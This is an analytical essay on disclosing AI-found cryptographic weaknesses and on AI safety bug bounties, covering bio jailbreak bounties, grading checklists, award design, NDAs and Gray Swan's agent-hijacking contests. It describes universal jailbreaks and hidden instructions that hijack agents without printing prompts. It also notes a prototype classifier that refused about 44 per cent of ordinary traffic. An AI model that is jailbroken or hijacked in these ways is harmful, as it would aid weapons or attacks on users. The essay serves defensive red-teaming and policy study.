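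An announcement gives adversaries a hint, but by the rediscovery formula it still helps if it shortens the replacement of affected systems by a larger factor than it speeds up rediscovery. Suppose, again with invented rates, that adversaries would find an unannounced weakness at a rate of 0.01 a month and operators would take 48 months to replace the systems. The chance that adversaries find the weakness before the systems are replaced is 38 per cent. An announcement that doubles the rate and cuts the replacement time to 18 months lowers the chance to 30 per cent. If it quadruples the rate, with the same 18 months, the chance rises to 51 per cent.

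Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own repairs forward, but Britain has not changed its timetable. It gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030, though British officials stressed that the dates were not optional. The slowest operators matter most, and there is little sign so far of how much they will speed up.

Rediscovery was probably fast even without an announcement, since at least two companies found weaknesses within months. Outsiders can't calculate a rate of rediscovery without the discovery dates, but adversaries could also use those dates to work out how hard the search had been. Both companies have unusually strong models, so others may take longer. If open-weight models stay less than a year behind the best models, though, a weakness that only today's best models can find will not stay secret until 2030.

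Leaks add to the rate at which adversaries obtain a method. If 200 people know the method and each has a one in 2,000 chance of leaking it in a given month, leaks add 0.1 a month. That is ten times the rediscovery rate in the example, so the number of people who know the method may matter more than whether the public knows it exists.

The title of a separate Anthropic paper leaked that November while the paper was under embargo. Anthropic had briefed many cryptographers on the paper, which described a theoretical attack on some of the newer standards. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Now It Can Be Told* that one of them, Charles Hoskinson, posted a cryptographic hash of the title, a code that would later prove he had known it without revealing it in the meantime. He did this to get credit for knowing the secret, and the method would once have been safe, but someone else used AI models to guess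 plausible titles until one matched. The harm was slight, because Anthropic published the paper the same day and the attack isn't practical.

The December warning leaked information in a similar way. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Valsorda, who inferred from the official advice what the government had probably left out. He concluded that a common type of encryption, based on 256-bit elliptic curves, was likely broken or much weaker than people had thought, and that RSA, an older method, might do as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume both were affected.

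An operator who believes Valsorda would replace elliptic curves first, while one who believes Prince would replace everything at once. If Valsorda is right, withholding the algorithms' names did little to hinder adversaries and left operators without official advice on where to start. If he is wrong, withholding them let a false answer spread. Either way, the case for hiding the names is much weaker than the case for hiding the method.

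Silence did other harm as well. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes increasingly dire speculation online, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency prices plunged and that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. On the day the NSA called for immediate action, it also joined two other government bodies in saying that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The two messages are compatible, since a danger that is years away can still take years to prepare for, but many readers evidently didn't see that.

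Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, fears that panic will lead organizations to replace their encryption in a rush, which costs more than a planned change and can knock important systems offline. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly, with NIST, its civilian standards agency, speaking for it instead of NSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which 21 cryptographers formed in late November, could help. It advises on how to disclose a break and how to tell the people it affects. Experts who had seen the evidence could have told the public how worried to be without describing the attack. But each person who sees the method might leak it, so the group would do better to examine a summary where that is enough.

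A zero-knowledge proof is another way to convince people that a claim is true without revealing how you know it. In *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, Bischoff describes how Google used one in March 2026 for a quantum algorithm that could break a common form of encryption. Google claimed the algorithm needed only 1,175 logical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, when experts had expected at least 20 times as many. Other researchers soon showed that Google's proof system would also accept false claims, and Google had to correct it. The algorithm stayed secret for only a few days.

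A sound proof of this kind would avoid Arrow's information paradox, because a finder could demonstrate a finding before handing it over. But it works only for claims a computer can check, such as how many steps an algorithm takes. A person still has to read a page of text to judge whether it would help someone build a weapon.

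## What AI safety bounties pay for

AI developers have partly solved this problem with bio bounties, which reward jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological weapons. The developer sets a fixed list of questions and compares each submitted answer with one it already has. Reviewers therefore don't have to assess unfamiliar text from scratch, and finders don't have to come up with dangerous questions.

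### From application to payment

The best-documented example began in August 2024, when Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* for a new universal jailbreak against safeguards it had not yet released. The safeguards were classifiers that blocked help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the bounty went.

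About 800 people applied. A Claude model scored their applications out of five for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people, nearly all of them high scorers. Some were professors or experienced red teamers, and others were keen newcomers. About 183 were active participants, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

Every participant got the same ten questions and a description of how the safeguards worked. Participants aimed to find one method that would get detailed answers to all ten. To claim an award, a participant sent the answers to HackerOne, which ran the program with Anthropic, along with message identifiers to prove that the answers came from Anthropic's model.

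Anthropic had already put the questions to a model without safeguards and turned its answers into checklists of key points. HackerOne's reviewers had Claude count how many of these points each submitted answer contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average for answers from the model without safeguards. The finder then learned which answers had passed and could usually resubmit once.

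The size of each award depended on how many questions the method answered. Anthropic received 113 reports and set aside 28 that were irrelevant or that the finder had replaced. None of the other 85 answered all ten questions. One report had seemed to, but only because Anthropic had installed the classifiers incorrectly. Anthropic still paid $95,000, mostly for partial successes. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417), so the program paid about $20 per hour.

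### What fixed questions contain and what they miss

Fixed questions limit how much dangerous text a bounty creates. Anthropic set ten questions, so the 113 reports contained many versions of the same ten answers. If finders had each chosen how to prove harm, every report could have contained a new hazard. Anthropic also chose questions that it did not consider information hazards. A developer can ask for answers that would add little uplift if they leaked, and finders can still prove that the safeguards failed, as long as the safeguards block those answers as strictly as more dangerous ones.

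Agreeing on the questions beforehand also means that a finder who clears them all doesn't have to argue about whether the jailbreak counts. Soon after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, SecurityWeek reported.

The list leaves out whatever the developer didn't think of. A bio bounty pays nothing for discovering that a model is unexpectedly good at a dangerous task outside the list, though that discovery may be very useful. Checklists have a similar problem because they measure how closely an answer resembles the unguarded model's. Graders using one could fail an accurate answer that takes a different approach and pass an answer that repeats the unguarded model's mistakes.

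If a method must clear every question to win the prize, the hardest question largely decides whether anyone wins. In Anthropic's 2024 round, more than 30 reports passed the easiest question and only four passed the hardest. The number of questions also matters. If a method works on 80 per cent of the questions a developer might ask, and its success on each is independent of the others, it has an 11 per cent chance of clearing a list of ten and a 33 per cent chance of clearing a list of five. A shorter list therefore makes the prize easier to win, but winning it is weaker evidence that the method is universal.

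An attacker may not need a universal jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that an alleged jailbreak limited to cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to Fable 5 within days of its launch. A bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks would not have rewarded that finding. Anthropic says it has since opened a HackerOne channel where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of the model.

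### How the rewards changed

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI companies and found that only Anthropic had a bounty for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI started one that month with its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025). It offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer ten questions in a new conversation with nothing set up in advance, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered using several prompts. In September, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) also required that the prompt not set off the company's moderation system.

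In April 2026, OpenAI opened the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) with half as many questions as before and without the earlier $10,000 award. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a continuous private program and doubled the reward to $50,000.

Anthropic also raised its rewards. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a newer version of its classifiers, in a round that ended on May 18 (Anthropic, 2025). Four days later it moved the participants to a continuing program on its new model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes later rounds with a maximum reward of $35,000. That was still the maximum in mid-2026, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

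| Start | Developer | Task | Top award |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic | Ten questions | $15,000, less for partial success |
| May 2025 onwards | Anthropic | Eight questions | $25,000, later $35,000, less for partial success |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Ten questions, one prompt | $25,000 to the first finder |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | The same, without setting off moderation | $25,000 to the first finder |
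| April 2026 | OpenAI | Five questions, one prompt | $25,000 to the first finder |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | A set biosafety challenge, no end date | $50,000 |

People can find jailbreaks at any time, so a continuous bounty suits them better than one run in rounds. Someone who discovers a jailbreak a month after a round closes has no legitimate buyer until the next one opens. OpenAI's program only partly solves this, since a finder must first pass its vetting and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Someone who finds a jailbreak by accident probably hasn't done either.

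Anthropic changed what it paid for as well as how much. From the third of the four systems in the table below, it paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones, and added 5 per cent for each especially detailed answer. It also gave participants practice questions with their checklists, and replaced four of the eight real questions with new ones. Reusing the same questions would have let participants tailor their methods to them, and Anthropic could have ended up with classifiers that worked well only on those questions.

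Cunningham and colleagues published results for each system. They count an attack as high-risk if it gets at least half the detail an unguarded system would give on more than five of the eight questions, and as universal if it does so on all eight.

| System | Queries sent | High-risk attacks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
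| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The production version has the lowest rate of high-risk attacks per query, but that rate is based on a single attack. If it had been no stronger than the earlier classifiers, participants would have found about 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 queries on average, and would have found one or none by chance about 12 per cent of the time. Anthropic also began paying less for narrower attacks, so a participant whose method got answers to six questions had less reason to report it. Unreported attacks would lower the measured rate just as a stronger safeguard would, which makes the versions even harder to compare.

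The bounty on the two-stage system found no universal jailbreaks, but expert red teamers outside the bounty did, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty may find nothing because the safeguard is strong, or because the people who could break it had better-paid work.

Pay per hour falls as safeguards improve, unless the reward rises to match. Participants spent about 1,736 hours in total on the production version without finding a universal jailbreak. Had someone found one in the next hour, a $35,000 award would have come to about $20 per hour worked by the whole group, and OpenAI's $50,000 to about $29.

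### Jailbreaks and security bugs at OpenAI

OpenAI's maximum payout for the worst flaws in its ordinary software, including bonuses, is more than three times what it pays for a universal biological jailbreak. It raised the top reward in its security bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. In November 2026 it added bonuses that can bring the total to $172,000, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

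The $172,000 is for an exceptional critical flaw, reported well, by a researcher with a good record. Other critical flaws in OpenAI's main products earn a base award of up to $30,000, so a universal jailbreak earns more than most of them. But unlike the bio bounty, the security program multiplies the award for a high-quality report, pays loyalty bonuses that grow over five tiers, and funds short campaigns on new features. OpenAI also applied the new rates to awards from the previous 30 days. A professional can build a career on these terms more easily than on one large prize.

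The maximum award is a poor guide to what finders earn. In March 2026, OpenAI's maximum was $100,000, but its average security award over the previous three months was $590.95, according to DIGIT. Awards did become more frequent after OpenAI raised the maximum in 2025. It had rewarded 209 reports in nearly two years before the increase, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* gives a total of 409 a year later. OpenAI's products also grew a lot in that year, so the higher maximum may explain only part of the rise.

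One likely reason for the gap between the two bounties is that OpenAI loses money and customers straight away when customer data is stolen, while a biological jailbreak would mostly harm people who have never used its products.

In March 2026, OpenAI launched a third program, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that are not quite security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It covers hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, and ways around its account restrictions. The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI refers people who find them to its private campaigns. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. These conditions rule out most catastrophe scenarios.

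The program has paid for few reports. A few days after the launch, its public page listed two rewarded reports, with an average award of $500. When the Effective Altruism Forum post appeared a few months later, the page listed six, and the recent average was $250, the minimum award. The main explanation in the post is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but it also suggests that few people may know about the program or that OpenAI may be interpreting the rules strictly to save money. Six awards are hard to interpret without knowing whether they came from a dozen submissions or 2,000, so OpenAI could help settle this by publishing how many reports it rejects and why.

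### Why most companies exclude jailbreaks

OpenAI is not unusual in keeping jailbreaks out of its public bounties. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) searched company websites, bounty platforms and the wider web for the flaw-reporting rules of 264 companies with substantial AI products, chosen from lists by the research firm Gartner. They found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies, and only 48 had rules that mentioned AI flaws. They then sorted the relevant passages by the type of flaw and whether the company would accept it. Two of them independently sorted a sample of 100 passages and mostly agreed.

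| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

Only 11 policies mention jailbreaking, so three out of 11 is a weak estimate of what the industry would accept. It is clearer that companies readily pay for flaws that expose their customers' data or their own models, and are much less willing to pay for ways to make a model produce harmful output.

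Companies gave several reasons for excluding various AI flaws. Eight said some reports showed no real impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Others mentioned results that nobody could reproduce consistently, risks too low to matter, or problems they couldn't patch. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent completely.

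The argument about the user's own session comes from ordinary software security, where someone who attacks their own account harms nobody else. It doesn't work for weapons advice, because the people at risk are strangers to both the user and the company. Infeasibility is a better argument, because if jailbreaks are plentiful, a company that offers to buy every one will pay indefinitely without becoming much safer. Bio bounties avoid both objections by paying only for broad jailbreaks in a field where the harm could reach other people.

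People whom these companies turn away may still be able to sell their findings legitimately to 0DIN, whose bounty program accepts jailbreaks of generative AI models. While Fable 5 was unavailable, 0DIN wrote that it already had 11 working jailbreaks when a single one made the news.

Piao and colleagues found public prices for AI flaws at 33 companies. Twenty used the same price scale for AI flaws and ordinary flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No company paid more for an AI flaw than for the worst ordinary flaws.

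### How open a bounty should be

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute published advice on such programs on September 2, 2025. According to Professional Security, it covers both bounty programs and disclosure programs, which give finders a way to report a bypass, and draws on the institute's experience of judging a public contest. The agencies recommend that developers define the scope clearly, make reports easy to track and reproduce, and deal with known weaknesses before opening the program. A developer that skips this last step will pay for reports of weaknesses it already knew about, and more people will learn of them.

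Infosecurity Magazine reported that the agencies listed how open a program should be, what incentives to offer, and how to judge severity as questions for further research. They also warned that sorting and managing the reports could take a lot of work, so a developer with a small team has a reason to start with a private program.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for the leading developers, ran the contest that the institute helped judge. Anyone can compete for prizes on its website, the Arena, by trying to make models break their rules. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes the new version of the contest, which opened in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants tried to hijack AI agents with hidden instructions, and Gray Swan released new scenarios every week until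 November 2.

Gray Swan decides who may take part according to what they could do with the model. Everyone on the public site gets a model with its safeguards on, in a simulated environment. For some private tests, Gray Swan provides models without safeguards and admits only vetted people who have signed non-disclosure agreements. This seems sensible, because tricking an agent into emptying a simulated bank account produces no weapons advice, so there is less to contain if a contestant talks about it.

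An open contest can also find people whom vetting would miss. The most successful red teamer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. A bounty that asked applicants about their experience in AI security or biology would probably have rejected the lawyer. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people can now do the work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The Arena's online community has about 15,000 members, and Fredrikson says it would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked to keep them interested.

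The new site therefore offers challenges for beginners, awards certificates, and invites the best performers to do paid testing work. A developer that runs a private bio bounty could recruit from contests like this one and judge applicants by their work on a harmless task instead of their CVs.

Anthropic ran an open contest on a more dangerous subject in February 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post about the research, invited anyone to try eight questions about chemical weapons over one week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody cleared all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak.

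The private bounty a few months earlier had used more hours and found no universal jailbreak, but it tested a prototype that refused about 44 per cent of ordinary Claude traffic, and a safeguard that refuses so much is hard to get past. The public contest apparently tested a later version that refused very few harmless requests, so the two results don't show that open contests work better.

The effect of the prize money is also hard to judge. Anthropic opened the contest without cash prizes and announced them two days later. All four successes came after the announcement, but the timing could have been the same without prizes if participants simply needed five or six days to find a method.

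### Paying for the whole or for the parts

OpenAI's first bio bounties promised the full award only to the first person to clear every question. This encourages finders to report a complete jailbreak promptly, but also gives them a reason to withhold an incomplete one.

Suppose a finder has a prompt that answers four questions out of five and thinks another week of work would give a one in five chance of answering the last. If the bounty pays $50,000 for all five and guarantees nothing for four, that week is worth an expected $10,000 and reporting now is worth nothing. The developer therefore doesn't hear about a prompt that already gets past its safeguards most of the time. Even if the developer offered $5,000 for the partial result, the finder would still wait if a fix would end the chance of winning the rest. To avoid this, the developer could pay for the partial result at once and let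 the finder continue on an unchanged copy of the system. Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged throughout the February contest so people could keep working on the same target.

A runner-up, like someone who submits a duplicate report, has a working jailbreak and no award. In the February contest, Anthropic had promised $30,000 to two winners, but it also paid $25,000 to the other two entrants who cleared every question. OpenAI says it may make smaller awards for partial wins at its discretion. Finders can't count on such payments when deciding whether to start searching or to report what they find.

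Anthropic's scaled awards are more predictable. If Anthropic had paid only for complete success in 2024, it would have saved most of the $95,000 but might not have received many of the 85 useful reports. However, scaled awards also let finders earn money from the easy questions and stop there. Anthropic's later shift towards universal jailbreaks was a reasonable response, though its bonus for detailed answers also pays finders to produce more hazardous text.

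Reproducibility thresholds raise a similar problem. The Safety Bug Bounty accepts a hijack of a user's agent only if it works at least half the time. Reviewers need some threshold because a language model can respond differently each time, so a single success may be a fluke. But attackers can retry a method or use it on many agents. A method that works one time in ten has an 88 per cent chance of working at least once in 20 attempts, and hidden text on a web page that hijacks 5 per cent of agents would hijack 500 out of 10,000. The Effective Altruism Forum post calls the 50 per cent threshold far too high for this reason.

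The threshold also encourages finders to make an attack more reliable, which makes it more dangerous if it leaks. A developer could instead ask finders to state how often the attack works, then check by running it repeatedly. Twenty automated attempts would usually confirm that a one-in-ten attack was real, and the developer could base the award on the harm the attack would do at that success rate.

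## Credit and non-disclosure agreements

Bio bounties pay finders in cash but generally forbid them to tell anyone what they did. A finder who accepts the terms gives up credit that might have led to a paper, a social media following or a job offer. How many people this deters depends on how much potential finders want credit.

### How much finders care about credit

Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, put this question to people who look for ordinary software bugs. They asked 56 hunters to list everything that affected their work, had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24. They then used the ratings to score each factor. In their model, the chance that a hunter values one benefit above another is the first benefit's score divided by the sum of the two scores. Money scored 0.191 and reputation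 0.048, so the chance that a hunter values money above reputation is 80 per cent. The last column below shows the same calculation for the other benefits.

| Benefit of bug hunting | Score | Chance of beating reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.191 | 80% |
| Learning | 0.170 | 78% |
| Enjoyment | 0.140 | 74% |
| Safe harbour | 0.118 | 71% |
| Flexible work | 0.095 | 66% |
| Career | 0.091 | 65% |
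| Community | 0.071 | 60% |
| Altruism | 0.062 | 56% |
| Reputation | 0.048 | – |
| Merchandise and other non-cash rewards | 0.013 | 21% |

Reputation came second to last in the survey, which surprised Akgul and colleagues because earlier researchers had thought it might matter as much as money. Sridhar and Ng, for example, had named experience and reputation as important motives. The survey results support them on experience, if by that they meant learning, but not on reputation.

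The low score probably understates the value of credit, because a reputation helps hunters get things they rated higher. Five interviewees said it brought them invitations to private programs, and others said that programs don't take unknown hunters seriously. The survey also left out academics who red-team models. They need publications to get or keep a job, and would presumably rate credit much higher than bounty hunters did.

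Bug bounty hunters ranked restrictive disclosure policies and NDAs 14th out of 16 challenges, far behind slow replies and disappointing decisions. Yet 18 of the 24 interviewees said they learned from bug reports that other people had published, and hunters rated the ability to read such reports as one of the most useful features of a bounty platform. A hunter who signs an NDA therefore gives up little, and most of the loss falls on the people who would have learned from the report. With AI findings, some of those people are attackers. Even honest hunters try published methods on other companies' products, as four interviewees described.

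### Why publicity rewards novelty and detail

Most of the credit for papers and social media posts goes to whoever is first. A tenth jailbreak based on a familiar trick gets no credit from a journal and very little on X, though the developer still needs to hear about it. A new kind of jailbreak brings a lot of credit, and it is also more likely to work on several companies' models because nobody has defended against it yet. The findings that bring the most credit therefore tend to do the most harm if the finder publishes them early.

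Readers also have to believe the claim, and the quickest way to convince them is to show the prompt or the model's answer. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* describes a dispute in which the two sides traded claims with little reproducible evidence, and it predicts that such arguments will be decided by which side has more credibility. Readers will usually believe a large company over an unknown finder, unless the finder publishes more detail.

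A researcher who waits for a fix before publishing can lose all credit for the finding. Suppose a paper is worth $20,000 to the researcher's career if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, and anyone who rediscovers the method publishes at once. If others rediscover the method at a rate of 0.2 times a month, the researcher has a 55 per cent chance of still being first after a three-month embargo, so the paper's expected value falls to about $11,000. Under a permanent NDA, it falls to zero. To compete with immediate publication, a bounty would have to offer about $9,000 for the embargo or $20,000 for the NDA. It could offer much less if the researcher had a way to prove who found the method first.

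### What finders sign

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that pay for biological jailbreaks, both require an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote OpenAI's rule that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." OpenAI's public notice for its GPT-5.5 bounty gives no end date for the duty of confidentiality. Anthropic forbids participants from revealing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the program without its express consent.

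Some items on OpenAI's list are more dangerous than others. Prompts and completions (the model's answers) can help an attacker, but an email in which the company rejects a report or disputes its severity can't, and keeping that email secret mainly protects the company from criticism.

There is a strong case for secrecy before a fix, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept it although they want to change the agreements. Anyone who read a working universal jailbreak could use it the same day. An NDA gives the developer some legal protection before it shows outsiders its test questions or an unreleased safeguard. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which help with hacking, even counts silence as a reduction in severity. A technique gets full marks for "discoverability" if it is public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. (If a developer set rewards by this scale,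 finders could lower their own pay by keeping quiet, so it would need to price each finding as if it were public.)

The case for non-disclosure weakens once the developer has fixed the jailbreak, except for dangerous text and methods that still work on other companies' models. Revealing that someone broke a safeguard in March and the developer repaired it in April seems unlikely to cause harm.

### What the secrecy costs

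NDAs may drive away good finders. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite mostly critical Hacker News comments about the GPT-5.5 bounty. One commenter found the subject very relevant to their interests but thought that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask." Others objected that participants have no recourse if OpenAI rejects their submission. Forum comments are weak evidence of what people do, and the bug hunters' ratings suggest otherwise.

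Both could be right about different people, if finders who want money sign and those who want credit stay away. An NDA would then bind the finders least likely to publish, when the developer wants to bind those most likely to.

People outside the bounties can still report jailbreaks to Anthropic, which invites anyone to do so by email. Anthropic promises no payment for these reports, and its safe harbour doesn't clearly apply to them, because the policy that contains it treats jailbreaks as out of scope. Someone who reports this way gives up the chance of a reward and takes on some legal risk, but remains free to talk about the finding.

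NDAs can also leave other developers unprotected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak under either NDA may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. For ordinary security flaws, by contrast, Anthropic asks finders to send a separate report to every affected AI company and promises never to restrict such reports (*Responsible Disclosure Policy*, 2025). The freedom to warn others matters more for jailbreaks, because they transfer between companies more readily than most website bugs do.

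Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge how safe a model is. If publication requires the company's consent and no results appear, they can't tell whether nobody broke the safeguards or the company refused consent. Anthropic has published some unflattering results, including the number of universal jailbreaks that participants found in earlier versions of its classifiers, but it chose what to release and when. A company would give the public much better evidence if it committed beforehand to publishing these counts for every round, which it could do without revealing any prompts.

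### Anthropic's open channel for cyber jailbreaks

In mid-2026 Anthropic opened a reporting channel with none of these restrictions. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic announced the channel as the US government lifted export controls on Claude Fable 5. The government had cut off access to the model over an alleged cyber jailbreak. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an NDA, but Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. The company's three programs now treat finders quite differently.

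| Anthropic program | Pays cash | Finder may publish | Finder may warn other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks for biological and similar weapons | Yes | Only with express consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
| Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | No | Yes, after agreeing the timing | Yes |
| Ordinary security flaws | Yes | Yes, after agreeing the timing | Yes |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that outside pressure explains the difference between the two jailbreak programs. Anthropic badly needed to show the government that it could handle cyber jailbreaks, but nobody had pressed it to do the same for biology.

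Differences between the subjects might justify some of the gap. Anthropic points to a long-held view among security specialists that responsibly publishing flaws helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to fix. A published answer about a pathogen gives defenders far less to do. That is a good reason to guard such answers more closely, but it doesn't explain why a finder should need permission to warn a rival developer or to describe a repaired jailbreak in general terms.

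The cyber channel relies on credit and goodwill, so if bug hunters' ratings are any guide, few professionals will spend weeks on it. Anthropic could both pay finders and let them publish, as its bounty for ordinary security flaws already does. But that bounty's policy requires finders to wait for written confirmation before they publish, and it sets no deadline for Anthropic to give it. If the company never replied, a finder who followed the rules could never publish. A fallback date, after which finders may publish without confirmation, would prevent this.

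### How Uber used a bounty to hide a breach

The most notorious misuse of a bounty NDA involved Uber. In October 2016, hackers stole the names and driver's license numbers of about 600,000 people from the company. According to the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *United States v. Sullivan* (2025), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was already investigating Uber's data security after a similar breach in 2014. Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, had testified in that investigation.

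Sullivan and his staff did not tell the FTC about the new breach. They tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty. In return, the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed an NDA that described the theft as vulnerability research. The hackers first signed with pseudonyms, then signed again with their real names once Uber had identified them. Sullivan helped draft the NDA and told the chief executive about it, but kept it from Uber's general counsel.

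The breach stayed hidden for over a year, until a new chief executive discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and told the public. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction, ruling that Uber could not make the break-in lawful by authorizing it afterwards in an NDA. Sullivan petitioned the Supreme Court in March 2026, according to the court's docket for *Sullivan v. United States* (2026). The NDA didn't protect the hackers either, and one of them pleaded guilty to computer crime in 2019.

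Nothing in the bio bounties resembles this deception, but on paper, Uber's payment looked like a generous award to a researcher who had agreed to keep quiet. When a bounty's NDA covers everything, outsiders can't tell whether a company that paid for a finding fixed the problem or hid it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that NDAs always let finders notify government bodies. An honest finder could use this exception if the company didn't act on their report, though it would not have led Uber's hackers to turn themselves in.

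### Acknowledgements and general write-ups

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose limiting NDAs to harmful outputs and full prompts. Finders could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or a set period had passed.

The simplest form of credit is a delayed acknowledgement, in which the developer names the finder after the fix and says little else. This is common practice for software flaws. In its security policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge finders, with their permission, in any public disclosure it chooses to make. An acknowledgement shows only that the developer accepted a report, so someone who found a universal jailbreak may get the same line of thanks as someone who found a minor bug. Adding the date and a severity rating would help and would reveal almost nothing about the flaw, though it would tell brokers and criminals whom to approach. Some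 finders might prefer a private reference they could show to employers and other bounty programs.

A general write-up gives more credit. The finder could state which model had the weakness, what kind of harm it allowed, how often the method worked, how long the developer took to fix it and whether other models were affected. Readers still have to trust the finder unless the developer or an independent reviewer confirms these claims. The write-up also creates an idea hazard, because naming the type of method narrows an attacker's search.

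The wait before publishing details can also vary. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* lets it shorten the usual wait if the details are already public or would help defenders stop attacks, and lengthen it if the patch is unusually hard to install. A jailbreak NDA could similarly base the wait on how many other developers still had to fix their models.

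### Proving priority with a hash

A finder who is waiting for a fix can use a cryptographic hash to prove who was first. A hash function turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the text or, in practice, find a different text that produces it. The finder posts the hash of a written description of the finding, then reveals the description when the embargo ends. Anyone can then hash the description and check that the codes match. Scientists used cruder versions of this centuries ago, as when Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram in 1676 and gave the solution two years later.

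A matching hash proves that the finder had that exact text on the day they posted the hash, but not that the finding was real. Someone could post hashes of 50 guesses and later reveal only the one that was right. With a jailbreak, the finder has to show that the prompt worked at the time, because the developer may have changed the model since. If the hashed text included message identifiers, as claims in Anthropic's 2024 bounty did, the developer could check them against its own records.

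Before its owner reveals the text, a hash shows that the owner has a secret, and it can expose that secret if the text is easy to guess. Charles Hoskinson's hash of an embargoed paper's title failed this way. A computer that tests a million titles a second can try a billion in less than 17 minutes. The standard precaution is to add a long random string to the text before hashing it. With 128 random bits, even someone who had guessed the exact title would need more than 10^38 attempts, on average, to confirm it.

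If one hash covers both the summary and the prompt, the finder can't prove anything to the public without publishing the prompt. Hashing them separately lets the finder reveal the summary and show the prompt only to a referee, and only if somebody disputes the claim.

Developers could also use hashes to settle the common argument over whether a report is a duplicate. Some of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed suspected that programs cheat finders out of payment. Four said that when a program called their report a duplicate, it helped to be added to the earlier report, because this showed that the managers weren't lying. A developer that posted a hash of every report on arrival could show the second finder the first report and prove when it came in. Showing the report would leak little, because the second finder already knows the flaw.

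### Proving that a flaw exists

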